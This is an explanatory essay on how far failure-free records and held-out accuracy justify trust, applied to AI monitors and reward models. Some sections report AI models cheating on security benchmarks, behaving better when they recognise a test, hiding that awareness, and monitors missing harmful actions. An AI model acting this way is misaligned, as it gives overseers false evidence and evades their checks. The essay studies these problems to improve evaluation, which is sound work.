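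The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings should have contained it. The 24 earlier shuttle flights had all returned safely, but engineers had found that gas had eroded O-rings on several of them. The design did not allow for erosion, yet NASA and the rocket's manufacturer came to treat some of it as an acceptable risk and kept flying.

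The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, he complained that officials took the success of flights with eroded seals as evidence that such flights were safe. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort about the next. Officials had also claimed a safety factor of three, because the erosion went only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal would fail. Feynman replied with the example of a bridge designed so that its beams won't crack under a certain load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because its design did not allow for any cracking.

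To illustrate the effect of the relabelling with invented figures, suppose that inadequate joints had a 95 percent chance of showing erosion within 24 flights, but only a 30 percent chance of destroying a shuttle in that time. If erosion counts as a failure, 24 flights without a failure would have been strong evidence that the joints were adequate, with a likelihood ratio of 20. NASA never had that record, because the seals did erode. If only the loss of a shuttle counts, the record is clean, but its likelihood ratio is about 1.4.

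In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, engineers and managers examined each anomaly, judged the risk acceptable, and so widened the range of what they would accept next time. Each step looked reasonable to people who had agreed to the one before. She rejected the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule.

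The same could easily happen with a monitor. Suppose its specification requires it to flag any attempt by an agent to read stored passwords. Several attempts go unflagged, none causes damage, and the team records them as expected behaviour. The team may be right, perhaps because somebody traced each case and found that the agent needed the passwords for its task. But if the team relabelled them only because nothing bad happened, the monitor's record now depends on luck as well as on its quality. A team can prevent this by writing down what will count as a miss before it looks at the results, and by keeping the original label next to any new one.

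### Failures that nobody notices or reports

A failure enters the record only if it occurs, somebody notices it and that person reports it, and these chances multiply. Suppose an inadequate component has a 95 percent chance of failing during a year of use, but people would notice the failure only half the time and report only a fifth of what they noticed. The chance of a recorded failure is then 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9.5 percent, so a year without one raises the engineer's confidence that the component is adequate from 50 percent to only about 52 percent. The reporting step is easy to neglect because it isn't technical. People may not report a miss because the form is long, the monitor belongs to a colleague, or they assume someone else already has.

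A 2026 study shows how much the number of failures found can depend on how hard people look. Cybench is a set of computer-security tasks in which an AI model has to find a hidden piece of text. The scoring program checks only the text, so a model that copies the answer from the internet also passes. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports that two earlier audits had found little cheating. The American standards agency NIST found it in 0.3 percent of logs, and another study found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs individually. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, so models solved only 26.1 percent of the tasks honestly.

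The three audits covered different runs, and the NIST figure includes failed attempts, so some of the gap may reflect differences in how the models behaved. Kouremetis published the work through Dreadnode, a security company with an interest in such findings. Still, anyone who trusted the scoring program because the earlier audits found so little would have been badly wrong about these runs.

Deliberate searches can also reveal weaknesses in monitors. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR in October, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

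### Models that recognise the test

The argument so far assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. This is true of rockets but may not be true of AI models. If an agent recognises a test and behaves well because of it, the test may contain no harmful actions for the monitor to miss. A monitor that is a language model could also, in principle, be more careful with transcripts that look artificial.

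Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation was a test. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Li and colleagues built on a 2025 study by Needham and others, which tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Larger models also seem to be better at this. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues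 examined the internal activity of 15 models and found that the ability grew steadily from the smallest, with 0.27 billion parameters, to the largest, with 70 billion.

Li and colleagues measured whether models recognise a test when asked, not whether they act on that recognition unasked. Researchers can check whether behaviour changes by telling a model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum user called peralice did this with Claude Fable 5.2, a model that Anthropic released in November 2026. The task had a shortcut that counted as cheating. The model took it in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (57 percent against 53 percent). This was a quick experiment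 in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

A drop of that size would make a clean test result much weaker evidence. Suppose a model would cheat in 34 percent of runs in ordinary use. Five test runs at that rate would have about an 87 percent chance of exposing it, and five clean runs would raise an engineer's confidence that it doesn't cheat from 50 percent to 89 percent. If the model recognises the test and cheats in only 7 percent of runs, five runs have about a 30 percent chance of exposing it, and the same clean result should raise her confidence only to 59 percent.

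Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how far models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The measured bias fell greatly in almost all the models tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When researchers weakened internal features that respond to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more.

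A model's ability to recognise a test doesn't make every test worthless, but testers can no longer assume that it makes no difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that whether a model detects a test, whether it behaves differently in one and whether that behaviour can be controlled from outside are only weakly connected in open models, although it studied behaviour in depth in just one model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and others in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. Li and colleagues note that a model might even misbehave in a simulation because it realises that nothing there has consequences, in which case a clean test would be stronger evidence than it seemed.

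Reading what a model writes won't settle whether it is treating a prompt as a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In every model, the probe could distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance, yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign that the model was treating the prompt as a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained two models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, one model still used 7.0 percent more type hints in tests, and the other used 65.3 percent more.

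Developers have begun to report the problem, but not always its size. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a forum user called cheema examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, a review of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Cheema objects that the company says little about how, or how much, the choices changed. Without that information, a reader can't work out how strong the evidence from a clean audit is. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model's outputs so often described the situation as a test.

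If a model can recognize a test, changing the model during the test may be better than giving up. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, a 2025 paper by Hua and others, describes a model trained to use type hints in evaluations but not in deployment. The researchers added a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations, which suppressed its awareness of the test and made it act as it would in deployment. If the method works on a model that learned to hide something worse than type hints, a test that finds no failures in that model regains much of its value as evidence. The method requires access to a model's internals, which for most commercial models only the developer has.

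### Doubts that no result could remove

An owner might complain that no test result could count against the critic. A failure would confirm the critic's doubt, but the critic could also explain away a clean result by saying that the model recognised the test, that nobody reported the failure, or that the testers looked in the wrong place. The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar charge against the psychologist Alfred Adler, whose idea of an inferiority complex could explain whatever a patient did. Mayo writes in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) that such a theory may be logically falsifiable and still be protected from ever being found false. If no failure-free record could count as evidence that a monitor works, the doubt about it is untestable.

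This reply is right about some critics. The average at the start of this section binds them too. A critic who would count a discovered failure against the monitor must give it some credit when a search comes up empty, unless she thinks the search had no chance of finding anything. Sometimes she is entitled to think so. In version A there really was no chance, and a model that recognised every test and always behaved well in it would leave testers in the same position. Her doubt might even be correct. But if she can't describe any search that would move her, her doubt rests entirely on her starting opinion, and she can't present the monitor's clean record as a point in her favour. An owner who would explain away every miss is in the same position. (People bring the same charge against those who doubt that much stronger future models will be safe, where the right tests may not exist yet.)

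A reasonable critic can usually name a search she would respect, such as a large random audit of passed actions, or planted attacks that include encoded commands. Before the search begins, she and the monitor's owner can each write down how likely it is to expose an inadequate monitor. If she writes 5 percent and the owner writes 95 percent, they disagree about the quality of the search, which they can test directly. The owner can secretly break copies of the monitor in 20 different ways, for instance by making one ignore base64, and let the search team examine them. If the team finds 12 of the 20 faults, the search catches about 60 percent of faults like those. If the same team then finds nothing wrong with the real monitor, someone who was 50 percent confident that it was adequate would become about 71 percent confident. The critic can still object that real faults are harder to find than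 planted ones, but then she should be able to suggest harder ones to plant.

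## What a run of failure-free trials can establish

If people would notice every failure, a clean record limits how unreliable a component can plausibly be. Suppose the component fails with the same probability p on every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. This shrinks as p grows, so a long clean run is unlikely if the failure rate is high.

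### The rule of three

Statisticians often draw the line at 5 percent. To find the failure rate that would produce a clean run only 5 percent of the time, set (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) traces the rule to medical statistics in the early 1980s, where it helped doctors interpret results such as a vaccine trial with no major side effects. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues) gives the exact figure for one common target: 4,602 failure-free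 trials support a claim, with 99 percent confidence, that software fails less than once in 1,000 trials.

The 95 percent means that a component with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing no failures. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound, which also depends on what someone believed before the trials. The two agree closely for someone who started out thinking that every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely, and that person's bound is 3/(n + 1).

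In version B of the monitor example, the monitor processed a million actions and flagged all 300 that independent investigators confirmed as harmful. The relevant n is 300, because a monitor can only miss an action that is harmful. The bound on the miss rate is therefore 3/300, or 1 percent. Including the harmless actions in n would wrongly lower the bound to three in a million.

Three in a million is an upper bound on the share of all actions that are both harmful and missed, provided that the investigators found every harmful action. That share depends on the agent as well as on the monitor. Suppose the monitor misses 1 percent of harmful actions and currently lets through three harmful actions per million actions. If a new agent misbehaves a hundred times as often, the same monitor will let through 300 per million.

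The rule also gives the number of cases a claim requires. To claim that the monitor catches 95 percent of harmful actions, an owner needs about 60 such actions without a miss. A claim of 99.9 percent requires about 3,000. One miss in 300 cases weakens the record but doesn't ruin it, since the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

### How far a clean run predicts the future

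A bound on the failure rate doesn't directly answer the question of how long a component will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered it for software that runs continuously. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and described an observer's prior beliefs about that rate with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving a further t hours is

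((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

One way to represent an observer with no prior knowledge is to set a to 1 and b to 0, which leaves

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After any period without a failure, such an observer should give the software a 50 percent chance of lasting that long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should therefore give it a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, a 91 percent chance of lasting another 100 and a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000.

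Failure-free trials alone can't practically show that a system meets a very strict target. For some aircraft equipment, regulators ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours. An observer with no prior knowledge would have to watch the software run without failure for 10^9 hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of lasting that long again. The target isn't excessive, since Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

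Prior knowledge helps only if it is already very strong. Suppose an observer can test the software for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini show that she must essentially have believed this before the test. The test then adds very little, and the case for the software depends on whatever justified her initial belief.

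Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in their 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by estimating how long testers would have to wait to see a failure. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to a failure is about 10^10 hours, or over a million years. With 10,000 copies of the system running in parallel, testers would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

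Fixing faults as they are found doesn't make testing short enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from debugging data on six programs, assuming that each would keep improving at the same pace. Finding the last fault that had to be removed would still have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In one set of large systems that Littlewood and Strigini mention, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

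Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that people use rarely but can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a one-in-a-billion failure drops to 16 days. AI monitors have some of this advantage, because a developer can run one on thousands of stored transcripts at once, but realistic harmful actions with known answers are scarce. Butler and Finelli also warned that checking whether an output is correct often takes much longer than producing it.

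Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at the debate after 20 years. Faster computers had made very large simulated tests possible, so the main doubts had shifted to whether testers could trust the test equipment and the method for deciding which outputs were correct. Other writers had often misread their earlier paper as setting a fixed limit on the reliability anyone could establish for software, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini called it absurd to claim that the same limits apply to all systems. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and general knowledge about similar systems.

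A critic therefore has to compare a monitor's record with the owner's claim, and can't dismiss the record by citing the aircraft results. For a claim of 99 percent, 300 well-chosen cases are enough. The owner can also make the claim easier to support by relying less on the monitor. Bishop and colleagues describe this happening at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its software protection system was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could provide more of the protection. Regulators accepted the revised figure, and later testing under realistic conditions supported it.

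### Evidence that a component has no faults

The even bet applies to an observer who knows only the record. Engineers often know more, because they have inspected a program or proved things about it. This kind of evidence bears on whether the program has faults at all, and Rushby and colleagues give a formula that connects it with the chance of future failures. Let p_nf be the probability that the program has no faults, and q the probability that it fails on any one trial if it does have faults. Then

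P(surviving n trials) = p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − q)^n

As the number of trials grows, the chance that a program has a fault but never fails shrinks towards zero, while the chance that it has no faults stays the same. A program that certainly has a fault, and fails on average once in 1,000 trials because of it, has less than a 0.01 percent chance of surviving 10,000 trials without a failure. If the program is instead 90 percent likely to have no faults, its chance of surviving them is just over 90 percent, and that chance stays above 90 percent however many more trials it runs.

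Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that showing a system is probably free of faults can save a lot of testing. Suppose a system will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime, and its owner wants to be 90 percent sure that it will never fail. The owner could show either that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands or that it is 90 percent likely to have no faults. Confidence in the absence of faults also carries over to a new user who makes the same kinds of demands in different proportions, whereas a measured failure rate may not.

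Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that this confidence can come from an organisation's history of producing similar programs that turned out to have no faults, and from knowing what share of faults a verification method usually catches. Both sources are imperfect, because nobody can be certain that an earlier program had no faults. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property of a program turned out to be false.

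Strigini and Povyakalo intended the argument mainly for simple products. Some oversight components are simple enough, such as a short program that stops an agent from writing files outside one folder. A monitor that is itself a language model is not, because it will almost certainly misjudge some transcripts. Its p_nf is close to zero, so the formula gives it no floor. This is a good reason to use simple programs for the checks they can do.

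### The worst prior that an assessor can't rule out

Even when p_nf is well above zero, somebody still has to supply a value for q, and experts find it hard to say how likely each possible failure rate is. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor instead states only the beliefs she can defend. A calculation then finds the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those consistent with her beliefs.

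Bishop and colleagues developed the idea after hearing engineers argue that being very confident in a strong claim let them treat a weaker claim as certain. For example, an engineer who is 99 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands might treat it as certain that it fails less than once in 1,000. But she still leaves a 1 percent chance that the system fails at least once in 100,000 demands. In the worst case, such a system would fail every time, which makes the chance of failure on the next demand about one in 100. To justify a figure of one in 1,000 this way, she would need to be more than 99.9 percent confident in the stronger claim.

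Clean trials help because they rule out the most extreme possibilities. Suppose an assessor can defend 90 percent confidence that a program has no faults, but has no idea how often it would fail if it had some. The program then completes 1,000 trials without a failure, and she wants to know its chance of surviving the next 10,000. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that in the worst case the remaining 10 percent sits on a single failure rate, q. By Bayes' rule, the chance of survival is then

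[0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)^11,000] ÷ [0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)^1,000]

| If the program has faults, it fails once in | Chance of surviving the next 10,000 trials |
|---|---|
| 100 trials | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 trials | 96.1% |
| 4,000 trials | 92.7% |
| 10,000 trials | 94.2% |
| 100,000 trials | 99.1% |

A program that fails once in 100 trials would almost certainly have failed already, so the clean run makes a failure rate that high very unlikely. A program that fails once in 100,000 trials will probably survive the next 10,000. The worst rate is in between, at about one in 4,000, because a program that fails that often could easily pass the test and then fail in use. Whatever rate a faulty program would fail at, the chance that this program survives the next 10,000 trials is at least about 93 percent.

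An observer with no prior knowledge would have put the chance of surviving the longer period at about 9 percent, compared with the assessor's 93 percent. Most of the difference comes from the assessor's 90 percent confidence before the first trial, and the 1,000 clean trials add less than three percentage points. The trials count for more over a shorter period, since the worst-case chance of surviving another 1,000 is about 97 percent. An owner who quotes the 93 percent figure should therefore expect most questions to be about the assessor's prior confidence.

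The prior that looks most pessimistic before a test may give an optimistic answer afterwards. For example, if an assessor assumes that a faulty program would fail every time, a single success proves that the program has no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that the worst prior depends on both the record and the prediction, so assessors should not reuse a prior that is cautious for one question to answer another.

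*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a more general version of the problem. An assessor divides the possible failure rates into ranges and states how likely each range is. From these, a formula gives the lowest probability that the software will handle a set number of future demands without failing. The formula applies even if the software has already failed a few times.

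An assessor who assumes less about the failure rate before testing needs to see more demands without a failure. In one example, she wants about 99 percent confidence that the software will handle its next 46 demands. If she treats all failure rates as equally likely, she needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. If she commits only to the probabilities that the failure rate falls in each of three broad ranges, chosen to agree with that same prior, she needs 46,861.

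In some cases the guaranteed chance of survival is zero. Suppose an assessor says only that a program is 90 percent likely to have no faults, and it then fails once in a million trials. The failure proves that the program has a fault. Because she set no limit on how often a faulty program fails, her claim allows for one that fails almost every time, and the guarantee is zero despite 999,999 successes. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result is correct, though it may seem too cautious, because the assessor was able to defend so little. To get a guarantee above zero, she must give some probability to a range of failure rates that excludes both perfection and near-certain failure, such as one failure in a million to one in 10,000.

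A monitor based on a language model will probably miss something eventually, so its owner will usually need to defend a range like this. Most monitors also don't need a guarantee of no failures. Salako and Muhammad give a version of the problem that allows a set number of future failures, which is closer to what a company wants to know about a monitor backed up by other checks.

Their paper also deals with what to do after a failure. An earlier result by Littlewood and Wright shows that keeping the whole record, including the failure, and assuming the fix changed nothing is stricter than fixing the fault and counting again from zero, as many engineers would. Suppose the target is 4,602 failure-free demands and the software fails on demand 3,000. Starting again would require 7,602 demands in total. Keeping the record would require 9,229 if all failure rates are assumed equally likely beforehand.

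### Building the record in stages

Rushby and colleagues estimate that one type of aircraft may make between 100 million and a billion flights over its lifetime, while the tests before certification might amount to 1,000. They argue that regulators initially need enough confidence for, say, the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying, rather than for the whole lifetime. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports a prediction for the next six months with a larger fleet.

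In the earlier example, with 90 percent confidence that the program has no faults, 1,000 clean trials mean it has at worst about a 97 percent chance of surviving another 1,000. If it survives those, it has at worst the same chance of surviving the next 2,000. The company can repeat this step, each time predicting no more trials than the program has already passed.

If the company releases the program in stages, a common fault will probably appear while few people depend on it, and the company can then stop the release. A rare fault may still appear only after the release has grown large. Staging doesn't make the program more reliable, so its worst-case chance of getting through all 10,000 further trials without a failure is still about 93 percent.

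A company could introduce a monitor this way by first running it on sessions that people also read. It could then stop having people read a small share of the sessions, and increase that share as long as the record showed no misses. It would need to keep auditing a random sample of the actions that the monitor passed. Without those audits, no miss could enter the record, as in version A of the monitor example, and each stage would add no evidence for the next.

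### When a history of use counts as evidence

Engineers call a component "proven in use" when they accept its operating history as evidence that it is reliable enough. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has an annex on using such histories to assess existing software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the annex's figures, which follow from the rule of three. For software that acts only on demand, the second of the standard's four safety levels requires 3,000 failure-free demands for 95 percent confidence, and the top level requires 300,000.

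These numbers mean something only under three conditions:

- The component is unchanged, with the same version running on the same hardware.
- The conditions of future use match those in which the history was collected.
- People detected and recorded every failure.

An owner who retrains a monitor or rewrites its instructions has to start a new record of failure-free trials or show why the change doesn't matter. The same applies to an owner who connects an unchanged monitor to a new agent, because the agent's behaviour is part of the monitor's conditions of use.

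Small differences in operating conditions can matter a great deal. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the operating history but sometimes occurs for a new customer, the software will fail repeatedly for that customer, even though the two sets of inputs are otherwise identical. In another case, developers assured assessors that a program didn't depend on satellite positioning signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

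A failure-free record can still raise confidence after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example in which a self-driving car moves to an area where difficult scenarios are rarer. The car has completed 200 scenarios in the new area without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises the guaranteed confidence from 84 percent to 90 percent. Further scenarios from the old area add less and less, because the assessor's prior assumptions limit their contribution.

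The third condition is especially hard to meet for a monitor that can intervene. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or stops it. If it allows the manoeuvre, later events usually show whether that was right. If it makes the car brake and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been pointless. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually with a simulation that may be wrong. A company whose monitor blocks an AI agent's commands has the same difficulty.

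Logs can also leave out what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad give a hypothetical record of 50,000 decisions with two misses and two false alarms. A log that recorded only "four errors" would look the same if all four were misses, which would be much more dangerous. Salako and Muhammad found that people can draw far too optimistic conclusions from such logs even when they try to be cautious.

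### Trials that are not independent

All the formulas above assume that, for a given failure rate, the result of one trial doesn't change the probability that the next one fails. Daniels and Tudor think this is usually false for software. Their simplest example is a program that counts its own runs and can count no higher than 65,535. It works 65,535 times, which by the rule of three suggests a failure rate below about one in 22,000, and then fails on the next run. Another program can't handle 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020.

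Defenders of the statistical approach accept that software always fails in the same way in the same circumstances. Bishop and colleagues say the uncertainty lies in not knowing which circumstances cause failure or when they will arise, and that probability is a reasonable way to describe it. Ladkin adds that it is fair to assume trials are independent when the software returns to a known starting state before each one, as some nuclear protection systems do. A monitor comes close to meeting this condition if it reads every transcript afresh, but not if it remembers earlier sessions.

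Daniels and Tudor prefer formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software before it runs, and Tudor's company sells tools for this. They also defend the aviation industry's software development standard by pointing out that, in nearly 30 years, nobody has attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software that followed the standard but failed to meet its requirements. This is also an argument from a clean record, though the record covers a development method rather than one program.

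A monitor that starts afresh each time can still have correlated results if the harmful actions resemble each other. Suppose the 300 harmful actions in version B came from ten incidents, and in each incident the agent repeated nearly the same command 30 times. A monitor that caught the first command would almost certainly catch the other 29. The record then contains about ten independent trials, and the 95 percent upper bound on the share of such incidents that the monitor misses is about 26 percent. The owner should report the number of distinct incidents as well as the number of actions.

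Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied assessors who think that trials are probably independent but aren't sure. Their model adds a second unknown, the chance that one failure is followed by another. If that chance is 100 percent, the first result repeats forever, and a million clean trials provide no more evidence than one. In one example, the assessors thought there was a 5 percent chance that results were positively correlated. As clean trials accumulated, their guaranteed confidence that the software met its target rose to a peak and then fell towards zero.

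Confidence can sensibly fall after an enormous number of clean tests. Even good software that fails very rarely should eventually fail if the trials are independent, so such a long clean run makes it more plausible that the tests can't reveal failures, perhaps because they are too easy or because the program that checks the answers is broken. The fall in confidence depends on the assessors giving no probability to the software being perfect, and Salako and Zhao report preliminary signs that the problem is much smaller when assessors give that possibility some probability. For a monitor that nobody thinks is perfect, an implausibly long clean run is a reason to check the test, for instance by planting actions that the monitor is known to miss.

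### Whether to be cautious or candid

Worst-case methods deliberately ignore some of what people believe. Winkler and colleagues object that a good decision needs an honest account of everything known, including uncertain knowledge. They use an example from the early literature on the rule of three. An established drug that makes organs visible on X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive a new version has such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent for the new version's risk, 12 times the risk of the old drug.

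Hardly anyone would have expected the new drug to be that dangerous. Winkler and colleagues suppose that a doctor initially expected the new drug to carry the same risk as the old one, and was 95 percent sure that the risk was below 0.75 percent. After the 167 clean cases, she should estimate the risk at about 0.02 percent and be 95 percent sure that it is below 0.11 percent. They also show that priors meant to express ignorance give very different results when nobody has seen a failure. Depending on the prior, the doctor's 95 percent bound could be anywhere from almost zero to 1.8 percent.

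In the paper's most striking example, the newborn daughter of one of its authors was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8 percent using that cautious figure and 5.3 percent using a prior based on expert advice. The cautious figure exaggerated the false-positive rate, which made a dangerous possibility look less likely.

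The same mistake could lead an engineer to ignore a monitor's alerts. Suppose a monitor has raised no false alarms on 10,000 harmless actions, and an agent takes 300 harmful actions in every million, all of which the monitor flags. If the monitor's false-alarm rate were at the upper bound of three in 10,000, it would raise about 300 false alarms per million actions, so only half of its flags would be real. At a more realistic estimate of one in 10,000, three-quarters would be real.

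Conservative Bayesian inference can avoid this mistake because it computes the worst case of the quantity the decision depends on. For the baby, that quantity would be the chance of illness, and the cautious assumption would be a low false-positive rate. The objection that it discards knowledge is harder to answer. Strigini and Povyakalo reply that much of the supposed knowledge isn't reliable. People learn to judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. But a software expert sees comparatively few products and rarely learns the true failure rate of a good one.

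The doctor had years of data on a similar drug, so her prior deserved some weight. A company building a new kind of monitor has little comparable data and a reason to be optimistic. When deciding for itself whether to stop human review, the company should still use everything it knows and check how much the answer changes under a more pessimistic prior. To convince a critic who doesn't share its optimism, it has to argue from assumptions the critic accepts. A worst-case calculation lets it do that without the two of them first agreeing on a complete prior.

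## Accuracy on held-out data as a reason for trust

Reward models hardly ever have a clean record. Even good ones get a sizeable share of test comparisons wrong, and their owners know it. An owner who wants people to trust one usually points instead to its held-out accuracy, measured on examples that the developer kept out of training. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The component judges most unseen examples correctly.
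2. Those examples represent the ones it will judge in use.
3. Safety depends on the component's average accuracy.
4. Therefore people can trust the component in use.

Owners of classifiers and monitors argue the same way. The first premise is often true and fairly easy to check. The other two are much weaker, especially when a developer trains a model to earn high scores from the component.

### What a good score establishes

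A component that had only memorised its training examples would do little better than guessing on new ones, so a good held-out score shows that it learned something more general. Suppose a reward model picks the answer that people preferred in 900 of 1,000 held-out comparisons. Its accuracy on further comparisons from the same source will be between 88 and 92 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A reward model that was right only 70 percent of the time would have almost no chance of scoring 900, so this test would have exposed a bad component, whereas a clean record of unknown origin might not.

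The score is only as reliable as the labels, however. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for reward models that uses GPT-4's ratings of answers as labels. When people judged a sample of the pairs, they agreed with GPT-4 on about 75 percent of those testing helpfulness and 78 percent of those testing harmlessness. A reward model with a perfect score on such a test would agree with GPT-4 even where people don't.

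The margin of error also covers only examples from the same source as the test data. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an online forum post, argues that it matters how far test examples are from the training data, so they shouldn't simply be sorted into those that match it and those that don't. A reward model tested on questions about cooking may do nearly as well on questions about gardening but much worse on computer code.

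### How optimisation changes the inputs

Before reinforcement learning starts, the second premise can be true, since the held-out answers may come from the same language model that the developer is about to train. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they are good or the reward model merely overrates them. After many rounds, the language model may write answers that it would almost never have written at the start. The held-out score is still correct for the old answers, but the reward model is now scoring different ones.

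*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as an example. If longer answers in the training comparisons are usually better, a reward model can learn to favour length and still do well on held-out comparisons. Reinforcement learning then lengthens the answers past the point where extra length helps, and the reward model keeps raising their scores. Gao and colleagues had seen trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Developers still guard against this. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, combines the reward model's score with a length penalty. Such a penalty doesn't correct faults that the developers haven't found.

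### Picking the highest-scored answer

Optimisation can do harm even if the language model never changes. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scored one. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the top score to 1 percent of answers, all of them bad, and ranks the rest perfectly. The pick is bad whenever at least one of these overrated answers is among the n, which has probability

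1 − 0.99^n

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the pick is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

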